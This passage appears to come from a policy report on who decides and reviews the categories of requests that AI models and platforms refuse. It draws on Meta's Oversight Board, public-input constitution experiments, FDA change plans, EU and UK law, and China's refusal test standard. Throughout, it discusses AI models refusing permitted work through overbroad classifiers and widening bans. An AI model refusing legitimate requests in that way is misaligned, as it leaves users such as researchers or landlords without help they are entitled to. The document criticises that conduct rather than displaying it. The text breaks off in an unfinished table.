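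For the fraud filter, the company might write: "Block requests for messages that use a false identity to obtain money or personal data, if the model's help would make the deception noticeably easier. Do not block requests to recognize, report or study such messages, or messages sent in the writer's own name." This rule covers the text about a parcel and a customs fee but not the landlord's reminder about overdue rent. Two reviewers could still disagree about whether the model's help makes a deception "noticeably easier" when the scam is so clumsy that anyone could have written it. But if the program blocked the landlord's reminder, he could cite the exception for messages sent in the writer's own name.

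## What outside checks have platforms and AI companies tried?

The landlord's exception helps him only if somebody hears his complaint, preferably somebody who didn't write the clause. People can challenge an agency's rule in court, but users of a private service usually can't challenge its rules that way, so a few companies have set up substitutes. Most of the experience with these comes from social media, where companies remove posts instead of refusing requests.

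### Meta's policy forum

Facebook's parent company, Meta, used to settle many changes to its content rules at a regular internal meeting, originally called the Product Policy Forum. Staff researched a problem, consulted outsiders and presented several options with a recommendation. From late 2018 the company published the minutes, which showed the options staff had considered. Anthropic and OpenAI publish nothing comparable about their everyday refusal categories.

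According to Meta's *Guide for Conducting Inclusive Stakeholder Engagement* (2024), the company's policy team plans how to reach outsiders around the world whenever it revises the Community Standards, Facebook's rules on what people may post. These conversations are private, and Meta typically doesn't name the people and organizations it consults, so the public can't easily tell whether it heard from the people a rule would affect most. The outsiders have no vote, and Meta can drop the procedure at any time.

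Meta has also run Community Forums, which borrow from the citizens' assemblies that some governments use. A 2022 pilot dealt with climate misinformation, and a later forum with bullying in virtual reality. Meta chose both subjects and treated the results as advice.

### A board that can overrule Meta on a single post

The Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, has more power. Meta funds it through a trust, but its members decide cases independently. Users who have lost an appeal inside Meta can ask the Board to take their case, and Meta can also refer cases. If the Board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. Meta has also promised to apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context where feasible.

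The Oversight Board can't change Meta's rules. It can recommend changes, and Meta must respond within 60 days but doesn't have to agree, as the Board's *Public Comment Appendix for Colombian police cartoon* explains. Unlike the SEC in *Chenery*, which could turn its reasons for one decision into policy for later ones, the Board depends on Meta to do so.

The Board also decides only a few dozen of the hundreds of thousands of appeals users submit in a typical year, so it looks for cases that suggest a wider problem.

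In one such case, in January 2022, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review all posts containing the drill rap track "Secrets Not Safe" because they feared it would lead to gang violence. Meta removed an Instagram post with a clip of the video. According to Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board*, the Oversight Board overturned this decision and recommended that users be able to appeal to it when specialist staff inside Meta decide a case. Requests from officials often go to those staff, so without this right, users whose posts are removed at officials' request could be the least able to get an outside review, even though they have the most reason to want one.

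### The exception that Facebook lost

The Oversight Board's 2021 decision on Abdullah Öcalan shows how a prohibition can widen without anyone deciding to widen it. Facebook's rules forbade users to support Öcalan or the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a group he helped found and that Facebook classed as a dangerous organization. In 2017 the company wrote internal guidance that let users discuss the prison conditions of people covered by this ban. The Board reported that the guidance was "inadvertently not transferred" when Facebook moved to a new review system in 2018.

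Three years later, an Instagram user encouraged people to talk about Öcalan's solitary confinement. A moderator removed the post, interpreting it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. Facebook told the user that it couldn't review the appeal because Covid-19 had reduced its capacity, but a second moderator did review it and agreed with the first.

Both moderators may have correctly applied the rules they had. A company that measured only how often its moderators agreed with each other, or with the written instructions, would have found nothing wrong. Facebook discovered the missing exception after the Board selected the case. It restored the post on 23 April, more than two months after removing it. The Board worried that moderators had wrongly removed many other posts in those three years.

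Facebook then restored the guidance and responded to 11 other recommendations, according to Engadget's *Facebook restores policy it 'lost' three years ago*. The Board could not have ordered Facebook to restore the guidance, but the company had little reason to defend the mistake once it was public.

An AI company could likewise lose an exception when an engineer moves a rule into a new classifier, as with the shortened ban on fake references.

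### One cartoon and 215 appeals

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a man. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, a collection of images that human reviewers have judged to break the rules. Software finds and removes copies of these images. Somebody had added the cartoon by mistake, and that one mistake led to what the Oversight Board called a "mass and disproportionate removal".

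The appeals should have exposed the error. According to the Board's decision, users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals, or 98%. The other five failed even though the image was the same. Each successful appeal restored only one post, and the cartoon stayed in the bank and continued to trigger removals until the case reached the Board.

When the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the cartoon again and concluded that it broke no rules. It restored the user's post and reversed all the remaining removals, along with the strikes and restrictions it had placed on users' accounts. Meta had penalized some of those users for an image that nobody had objected to when they posted it, much as the communications commission had fined the television stations.

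The Board then recommended that Meta automatically reconsider any image in its banks when users often appeal its removal and often win, and that it disclose the appeal rates that would trigger this. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* lists the company's response as "implementing in part". CDT (2022), a digital rights group, had complained in its comments on the case that Meta published little about the bank. The group thought the bank was probably Meta's own but couldn't tell whether it included the industry's shared database of terrorist content.

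The same trigger would suit a refusal category. If users appealed 215 blocks under the clause on forged references and won 210 of those appeals, the company should review the clause without waiting for another complaint.

### The rule changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to each other's posts. It loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. It also limited its automatic searches mainly to severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and left users to report lesser ones.

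These changes narrowed Meta's prohibitions. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said its systems had become too restrictive and that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. This was probably the largest reduction in prohibited categories on any big platform, and Meta's own leadership made it soon after an election had changed the political climate.

The Board responded in April 2025. It criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and said Meta had published nothing about whether it had studied their effects on human rights beforehand. It asked Meta to assess those effects and report on them, but it could only comment on the rules, which affected billions of posts. It could overrule Meta on individual posts, and in decisions published the same day it ordered Meta to take down three that had supported violence during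 riots in Britain the previous summer.

Even someone who welcomes the January changes might worry about how Meta made them, because a company that can loosen its rules overnight without consulting anyone can also tighten them that way.

### What the Board could do by the end of 2026

In 2026, the Oversight Board could still use its power over individual posts to enforce prohibitions as well as restrain them. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake, ruling that the video contained hate speech against refugees. Meta's *Oversight Board* page lists other recent cases, including one about an AI-generated monk who asked for donations.

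The Board has also commented on matters beyond single posts. In June it found that an account ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). The German-language report *Meta* (2026) describes the Board's September view that Meta's plan to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries had benefits for free expression but also carried risks.

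On 20 October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of elections, including in Brazil, and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics suspected suppression. Outsiders have trouble telling a glitch from suppression, and either can harm someone's efforts to organize a protest before an election, even if an appeal later succeeds. The statement was not binding because it was not a decision in a case.

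### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

AI companies have mostly tried to involve the public earlier, when they write the principles. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help govern technology, to train a model on principles that members of the public had written. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*, published in 2024. It worked as follows:

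1. About 1,000 US adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's.
2. They contributed 1,127 statements on how an AI system should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes.
3. The software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept statements that had strong support in every group.
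4. The researchers removed duplicates and rewrote the rest in the form that Anthropic's training method needed, such as "choose the response that…".
5. They trained one small model on these principles and another on Anthropic's own, and compared the two.

The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. It put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. This observation is only qualitative, but it suggests that who writes the principles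 can affect how much a model refuses.

The consensus rule in step 3 excluded a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty first, because the groups disagreed about both. Requiring agreement across groups is sensible for a shared text, but it removes the kind of question on which a company most needs a legitimate answer, such as whether adults may ask for erotica.

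The public participants wrote a whole constitution, but Anthropic decided which part to use and did not adopt the full document for its commercial models. In March 2024 it announced that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies the company had run with around 1,000 people. In August 2025, its *Collective alignment* reported a larger exercise that connected public opinion to specific changes in the Model Spec.

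About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement if OpenAI compared the answers two at a time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

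OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into new wording. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In the other, a model looked for patterns in them, proposed changes and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed that people wanted the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read everything with many more participants.

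In the automated version, software again drafts policy, this time from public opinion instead of failures. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy", because people find those parts harder to interpret. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals. Someone who ranked four answers about a political joke might not expect the general rule a model inferred from that ranking.

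OpenAI made the final decisions in an internal review. It adopted some proposals for the next version of the Spec and postponed others. The adopted changes included clarifications where participants wanted behavior that the principles already supported but the wording left unclear. OpenAI did not adopt changes in two areas where participants were more permissive than the Spec, political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults. It worried that looser rules on political content could enable mass manipulation. It also noted that participants had judged differences in behavior without weighing one principle against another, such as access to erotica against children's safety.

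These concerns are reasonable, and a survey of individual preferences is a poor way to detect them. Still, public input had the least effect where it would have narrowed a prohibition. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially at the level that customers can't override, which contains the strictest prohibitions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but so far the process has let about 1,000 people advise OpenAI.

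### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI models and invited public comment before using it. The code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Microsoft AI announced the draft as a "public consultation" in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The company had already consulted experts, and it gave the public six weeks to comment, until about 26 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code in training after the consultation.

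Of these AI examples, Microsoft's process most resembles notice-and-comment rulemaking. People could read the full text before it affected any model, whereas OpenAI's participants saw only prompts and answers. But Microsoft, unlike an agency, can ignore every comment.

Microsoft also decided which questions to present as open. Suleyman mentioned some, such as how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. The draft presents other contested questions as settled. It states that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare. Anthropic considers the question uncertain enough that it has banned needless cruelty toward its models, so a rule on such abuse might be quite different if the public set the agenda.

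### Should the public write the constitution?

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks consultation is too weak. His 2024 essay *Public Constitutional AI* argues that AI systems increasingly exercise authority over people in areas such as medicine, education and law, and that this authority needs legitimacy. A company that trains its model on written principles makes those principles public, but Abiri objects that people still can't see why the model made a particular decision, and that the principles don't come from the political community that has to live under them.

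He proposes that citizens deliberate and write an AI constitution. "AI courts" would then decide concrete disputes about what its principles mean, and developers would train models on both the constitution and those decisions. A ban on impersonation would have authority because the public wrote it, and models would learn how to apply it from rulings such as one on the wedding toast.

The most common objection is that a small group can't represent everyone. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate majority opinion to within about three percentage points, but it will probably miss rare users. If 1 adult in 100,000 does research in number theory, the sample has about a 1% chance of including one. Huang and colleagues recruited only Americans, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. A larger, more international sample would measure opinion better, but number theorists would still need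 another way to be heard. Such a sample would also make Abiri's political community harder to identify, because people use the same model in countries that permit surrogacy and countries that ban it.

Principles broad enough for most people to accept may also settle very few cases. Judge models disagreed about many of the rules that He and colleagues took from an earlier Anthropic constitution, and they would probably disagree about "balanced information" too. Abiri's courts are a good answer, and a better one than asking citizens to write longer rules. But if most of the rules' content comes from rulings, the judges will decide much of what a model refuses, and how they are appointed may matter more than the assembly's text.

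Public deliberation is also too slow to use for approving each new category. An assembly couldn't have met in the three days between the joint statement on cryptography and Anthropic's ban. A public constitution could still let staff act in an emergency and require them to justify the restriction later.

The hardest problem is control of the agenda. OpenAI selected the prompts and prepared the answers that people ranked, and the researchers who worked with Anthropic decided how to merge and rewrite statements. A company that runs the process voluntarily can also ignore the result. A legislature could convene the assembly and make its text binding, but in the United States, a company might argue that *Moody* bars the state from choosing what its model must say. Abiri's proposal therefore depends on a company giving up control voluntarily or a court allowing the state to impose the assembly's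 text.

### Which checks reversed an expansion?

The table compares the designs by who holds the power in each.

| Check | Who proposes | Who decides | Does an outside view bind? | Effect on prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's policy forum | Meta's staff | Meta | No | Advice before a change |
| Oversight Board on posts | Users or Meta bring a case | The Board | Yes | Reversed two accidental expansions |
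| Oversight Board on policy | The Board | Meta | No, but Meta must reply | Advice, some of it accepted |
| Public constitution | About 1,000 US adults | Anthropic | No | One principle added to Claude's constitution |
| Collective alignment | OpenAI's researchers and a model, from survey answers | OpenAI | No | Some changes to the Spec; looser rules in two areas not adopted |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft | Microsoft | No | Comments before training |

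Only the Oversight Board clearly got an expansion reversed. In both the Öcalan and the cartoon cases, Meta gave way before the Board had ruled, because the prospect of a binding decision made the company re-examine its reasons and it found them inadequate. Both expansions were also mistakes that Meta had no wish to defend. The Board has much less influence over a change that Meta's leadership wants, as in January 2025. No outside check in the table has stopped an expansion before it took effect.

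An AI company could fairly easily give a review body the Board's power over single cases when a classifier caused the refusal. If the review body decided that a number theorist's session should not have been blocked, staff could add an exception that day and look for similar sessions, as Meta did with the cartoon. Refusals that come from training are harder to reverse. Meta could restore a post because it still had a copy, but when a model has learned to avoid factoring problems, there is no deleted answer to restore. The review body could order the company to retrain the model, but the number theorist might wait months to find out whether the retraining had worked.

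## What have regulators tried for rules that keep changing?

Retraining a model to undo a mistaken refusal can take months, so it is better to catch the mistake before the update goes out. A regulator can require review before release by making approval a legal condition of selling a product. Some regulators also keep lists of prohibitions that need regular additions, and have had to decide who may add to them. The United States, the European Union, Britain and China all have working systems. Only China's directly governs what a model refuses, but an AI company could copy parts of the others.

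### Approving updates before they exist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. This works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the agency to approve predetermined change control plans, which describe changes a manufacturer intends to make later. Under *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* (GovInfo), a change consistent with an approved plan needs no new application.

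According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should contain:

- a description of the planned changes, which should be few, specific and possible to test
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

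*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same parts in the current version of the guidance, which the agency issued in August 2025.

A manufacturer can't use a plan to change what a device is for. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must apply again before marketing the device for that purpose, because the plan did not mention prediction or explain how to test it.

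The manufacturer must also follow the approved method. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the FDA has already accepted a change in the manufacturer's plan. If the manufacturer makes that change but checks the result against a different reference standard, it needs a new application.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. This would expose a series of small changes, such as the repeated 4-point increases in refusals of chemistry students' questions. If the manufacturer can't resolve an update's test failure, it should record the failure and not release the update. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having its devices seized.

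The statute also stops unreviewed changes from spreading between products. Many companies get a device approved by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. The FDA must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the older device's plan. AI companies have no such rule when they copy one another's restrictions.

One device with a plan is Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature, which alerts people to signs of possible high blood pressure. The FDA received the application on 21 February 2025 and cleared it on 11 September, a little under seven months later (FDA, 2025). According to its letter to Apple, the agency reviewed and cleared the plan along with the device.

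Plans are still fairly uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorized from April to June 2026 and found plans mentioned in the records of 12. The agency will also consider plans that let software install updates without a person's involvement, and it suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. But in November 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI devices, according to Healthcare Dive. The plans approved by then are therefore better evidence about changes that people make than about automatic expansion.

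### A change plan for refusals

A company could write a similar plan for the fraud filter in the earlier example. It might read:

- **Permitted changes:** add new kinds of scam message, and move the classifier's cut-off anywhere between 40% and 60%.
- **Tests:** try each update on known scams and on 1,000 permitted requests that resemble them, which the people training the filter have not seen.
- **Pass marks:** catch at least as many scams as before, and raise refusals by no more than 2 percentage points for any group of users, compared with both the original filter and the latest one.
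- **Expected effects:** name the people most likely to lose access, such as landlords and debt advisers, and estimate the combined effect of all the changes.
- **Failure:** discard an update that misses a pass mark, and restore the previous version if users win most of their appeals.

New applications and small changes to the threshold would fit into this plan, but a wider definition or a new category would not, because it would change the filter's purpose.

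The company might not notice when an update crosses that line. Suppose the retrained filter passes every test but also begins to block men who ask for a dating profile that adds three inches to their height. The filter's stated purpose covers false identities used to obtain money or personal data, so this is a new use, like the alarm that learned to predict. If the test set contains no dating profiles, the tests won't reveal the change, and someone would have to read a sample of the newly blocked requests to find it.

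A medical device is also easier to judge than a refusal category. Doctors broadly agree that an alarm should detect emergencies and stay silent otherwise, so the FDA can check whether an update makes it better at this. Whether to ban erotica is a value choice, which somebody would have to make before an approved plan could limit how the ban grows.

The other difference is that the FDA is independent of the manufacturer. An AI company that wrote and approved its own plan could loosen the pass marks whenever an update failed. It could reduce this risk by having an outside body approve the plan, or at least by requiring its own board to approve any change to the pass marks.

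### Different approvers for different lists

The EU's AI Act separately lists banned practices and high-risk uses. High-risk uses are legal but carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add uses to the high-risk list through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under a power legislators gave it.

Article 7 of the AI Act limits this power. The new use must fall within an area already on the list and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* names education, employment, law enforcement and border management among these areas. In judging the risk, the Commission must consider how far people depend on the system's decisions, how easily someone can reverse them, and the benefits of using the system. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the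 member states' governments, can block an addition within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power.

The Commission can also remove a use from the list, but only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

For banned practices, the Commission can only propose a change, and the Parliament and Council have to pass a law. They did so in 2026 to ban "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban followed an international outcry over such images from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

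On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to simplify the AI Act. Members of the European Parliament proposed adding the ban to this existing bill. The Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

The resulting regulation entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports. Its ban on nudification tools has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

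That is just over a year from the original proposal, and less than seven months from the deal. The AI Act took more than three years to pass. The Omnibus probably moved faster because it also postponed duties for high-risk systems that would otherwise have started in August, which gave legislators a deadline. A ban that can't be added to a bill with a deadline could take much longer.

The ban covers companies that sell AI systems for making these images and people who use AI to make them. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that it also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such use. This provision applies to general image models, whose developers will presumably rely on refusals and filters. The legislators decided which images a system must not produce, but each developer still has to write the category its classifier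 enforces. A developer that blocked every unclothed figure, including Renaissance paintings and anatomy diagrams, could satisfy the ban while refusing far more than it requires.

The EU lets its executive list a use of AI as high-risk, which adds safeguards but doesn't make a model refuse anything. Only legislators can ban a use outright. A company could similarly let staff place a subject under closer monitoring but require more senior approval to refuse requests about it.

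### A minister's list, with Parliament's approval

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and imposes stricter duties for "priority offences", of which there are more than 130, according to the regulator, Ofcom (2026). Platforms must assess the risk of these offences, take measures to reduce it, and quickly remove the content once they know about it.

A minister can add an offence by regulations, but both Houses of Parliament must approve them, as Lewis Silkin's *Happy birthday to the Online Safety Act* (2025) explains. Members can accept or reject the draft but can't normally amend it, and they very rarely reject one.

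The government used this procedure to add the offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm. It announced the change on 8 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced amendment to Online Safety Act 2023*. A minister laid the draft regulations before Parliament on 21 October. They also added cyberflashing, the sending of unsolicited sexual images. A Commons committee debated the draft on 18 November and a Lords committee on 4 December. The regulations came into force on 8 January 2026, four months after the announcement.

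Ofcom then had to update its guidance. It opened a consultation in March and published its decisions in its *Statement* (2026) on 25 June. The offence had therefore been on the list for more than five months before platforms had the final guidance. Mishcon de Reya's *New priority offences under the Online Safety Act* (2026) advised platforms to review their risk assessments and moderation policies promptly.

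Ofcom also decided how to group the new offences, combining self-harm with suicide as one kind of illegal harm and making cyberflashing a separate one. Parliament had approved the offences, but Ofcom shaped the categories platforms work with. An engineer who turns an approved rule into a classifier prompt has a similar influence, usually without a public consultation.

The minister can make something a priority offence only if it is already a crime. Parliament had already made encouraging serious self-harm a crime when the minister added it to the list. The regulations changed what platforms had to do about the offence, but not its definition. An AI company's staff have no such limit if they can define a refusal category and start enforcing it on the same day.

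This list mainly concerns what users post or send to one another, whereas most refusals happen in a private conversation with a model. In both settings, a rule can affect people it was never meant to cover. For example, a woman who writes about recovering from self-harm commits no offence, but a filter for encouragement of self-harm may flag her post, and a model may refuse to help her write it.

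### Questions that a Chinese model must refuse

China's standard on generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation from a research center at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 risks:

| Group | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Harming the national image |
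| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by regional origin |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Damaging someone's reputation |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content |

Companies must build a bank of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, covering the first two groups, and another of at least 500 questions that it should not refuse. The second bank must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious or other beliefs. In the standard's reference test, an assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second.

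The second threshold of the Chinese test is the most useful for anyone worried about excessive refusal, because it prevents a model from passing by refusing every question about politics. The EU and British rules described above set no numerical limit on how much a company may block.

However, a model can meet the limit while refusing every question on a subject. Each subject in the second bank needs only 20 questions, so a model that refused all 20 about history and answered the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 4% and would usually pass. Similarly, a model could answer every question about one prohibited risk in the first bank and still refuse 96% overall. Separate thresholds for each subject and risk would fix both problems.

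The test also measures whether the model answers, regardless of the answer's quality, so a vague paragraph that repeats the official position on a historical event could count. The standard has a separate instruction for companies to improve accuracy, but it defines accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception".

The categories serve political control. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) attributes China's generative AI standards to its leaders' concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. A ban on harming the national image could easily cover accurate criticism of the government, and a high score on the test would not make the ban legitimate.

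The state sets the categories, and companies keep the tests current. Companies must update both question banks at least monthly and a library of at least 10,000 prohibited keywords at least weekly. Some categories can also grow without a new version of the standard. The first group ends with "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so a new law can add to what a model must refuse. Three other groups end with similar catch-all entries.

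Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard alongside universities and state bodies. The authorities issued it on 25 April 2025 but did not post it on the standards committee's website until 30 June, four months before it took effect. A catalog entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists it as recommended, but the standard also supports the registration of AI services, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. CSET questions how far companies will follow it while they are rushing to release new models.

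### Adding a rule is easier than removing it

The table sets out who holds each power and how long the examples took.

| Design | Who starts a change | Who approves it | Speed | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Manufacturer | FDA, once for the whole plan | Under seven months for Apple's device and plan; later changes under a plan need no further approval | The manufacturer restores an earlier version |
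| EU high-risk list | Commission | Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Three months for objections, or six if extended | Another delegated act |
| EU banned practices | Commission, with amendments from legislators | Parliament and Council | Just over a year from the Omnibus proposal | New legislation |
| UK priority offences | Minister | Both Houses of Parliament | Four months from announcement to effect | Parliament changes the law, or a court strikes down regulations that exceed the minister's power |
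| China's standard | State standards bodies, with companies updating the tests | Two state agencies | About 14 months from an earlier technical document to the final standard; tests change monthly | The agencies revise it |

A manufacturer has a commercial reason to withdraw an update that makes its device worse. Nobody has an equally strong reason to remove items from the public lists. A minister who adds self-harm to a list can announce that children will be safer, but one who removes an offence has to explain why platforms may now do less about it. Staff at an AI company face a milder version of this problem, since nobody wants to have lifted a restriction shortly before a disaster.

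The EU's AI Act offers a partial remedy by stating what the Commission must find before it removes a use from the high-risk list. A company could likewise write down the conditions for ending a refusal category on the day it adds that category. For the cryptanalysis ban, one condition might be that banks, browsers and messaging services have stopped relying on a given cipher. Even then, someone would have to consider the old messages that the cipher still protects.

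## What must users and outsiders be told?

Conditions for ending a refusal category do little good if nobody outside the company knows that the category exists. Outsiders could find out through four kinds of disclosure. For the landlord whose rent reminder ran into a fraud filter, they might read:

- **The rule:** "We block messages that use a false identity to obtain money or personal data."
- **A change to the rule:** "Since Monday, we have blocked messages that our filter rates at least 30% likely to be scams. The cut-off used to be 50%."
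- **The reason for a particular refusal:** "Our filter classed your message as suspected fraud. You can appeal here."
- **Error rates:** "Last month, the filter wrongly blocked 2% of permitted payment reminders."

A company can give any one of these without the others. If the landlord is given only the rule, he can see that his reminder is allowed, but not why the filter blocked it or whether other landlords have the same trouble. European law requires all four from social media platforms, but much less of that law applies to a chatbot that declines to answer.

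### What the European Union requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services that carry, store or search through other people's content. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 14 requires a service to explain in its terms how it restricts what users provide, including any use of algorithms, and to tell users about significant changes to those terms.
- Article 17 requires a service that hosts content to give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account. The statement must cover the facts, the law or clause behind the decision, any use of automation, and how to contest the decision.
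- Article 15 requires a service to report at least once a year on its moderation, including indicators of how accurate its automated tools are and how often they may be wrong.

These duties concern information that users provide, which includes prompts but not a model's answers, because the company's own system writes those. A company could therefore argue that it isn't moderating content when its model declines to write a rent reminder for a landlord. The landlord would have a stronger claim to a statement of reasons if the company suspended his account, though the company might still dispute that a chatbot hosts content.

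On 31 August 2026 the EU put ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* classes it as a very large online search engine, meaning a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks to society, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

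The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat that doesn't always search the web. They see a case for treating the chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but the Commission hasn't settled this. For now, someone who asks ChatGPT to search for news about a protest has a better claim to the DSA's protection than someone who asks it for a rent reminder.

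### What Britain and California require

Britain's Online Safety Act requires the largest social media services, which it calls Category 1, to follow their published terms as well as disclose them. With some exceptions, these services may remove posts, restrict access to them or ban users only as those terms allow. If the same duty applied to AI companies, they could not lawfully use a classifier that blocks more than their written policy prohibits, as some classifiers now do.

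The duty doesn't apply to them. According to LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026), to be in Category 1 a service must let users share content with one another, recommend content to them, and have more than 34 million monthly users in Britain, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share posts. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* (July 2026) includes Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora and Reddit in Category 1. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* explains that Ofcom has placed ChatGPT's search tool under other rules, but not the underlying chatbot.

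The details are unfinished even for social media. Ofcom consulted on draft guidance for the Category 1 duties until 2 October, and Bristows' *Ofcom publishes its register of categorised services* says the final decision is still to come.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates AI developers directly and requires the largest ones to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they make a "material modification" to it, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives them 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification", so a company has some room to decide that a change is too small to require a justification.

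Most everyday refusals fall outside the framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits catastrophic risks to those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A clause on forged references meets neither condition. Even the December ban on cryptanalysis may fall outside the framework when a person directs the attack.

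SB 53 also requires a developer releasing a new or "substantially modified" model to publish any general restrictions on how people may use it. This second duty is broader than the first because it includes everyday rules, but it applies only at the time of release. If the developer adds a refusal category to the same model six months later, it must publish again only if the addition counts as a substantial modification. The developer's own framework describes how the developer decides this.

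| Disclosure | EU Digital Services Act | UK Category 1 duty | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
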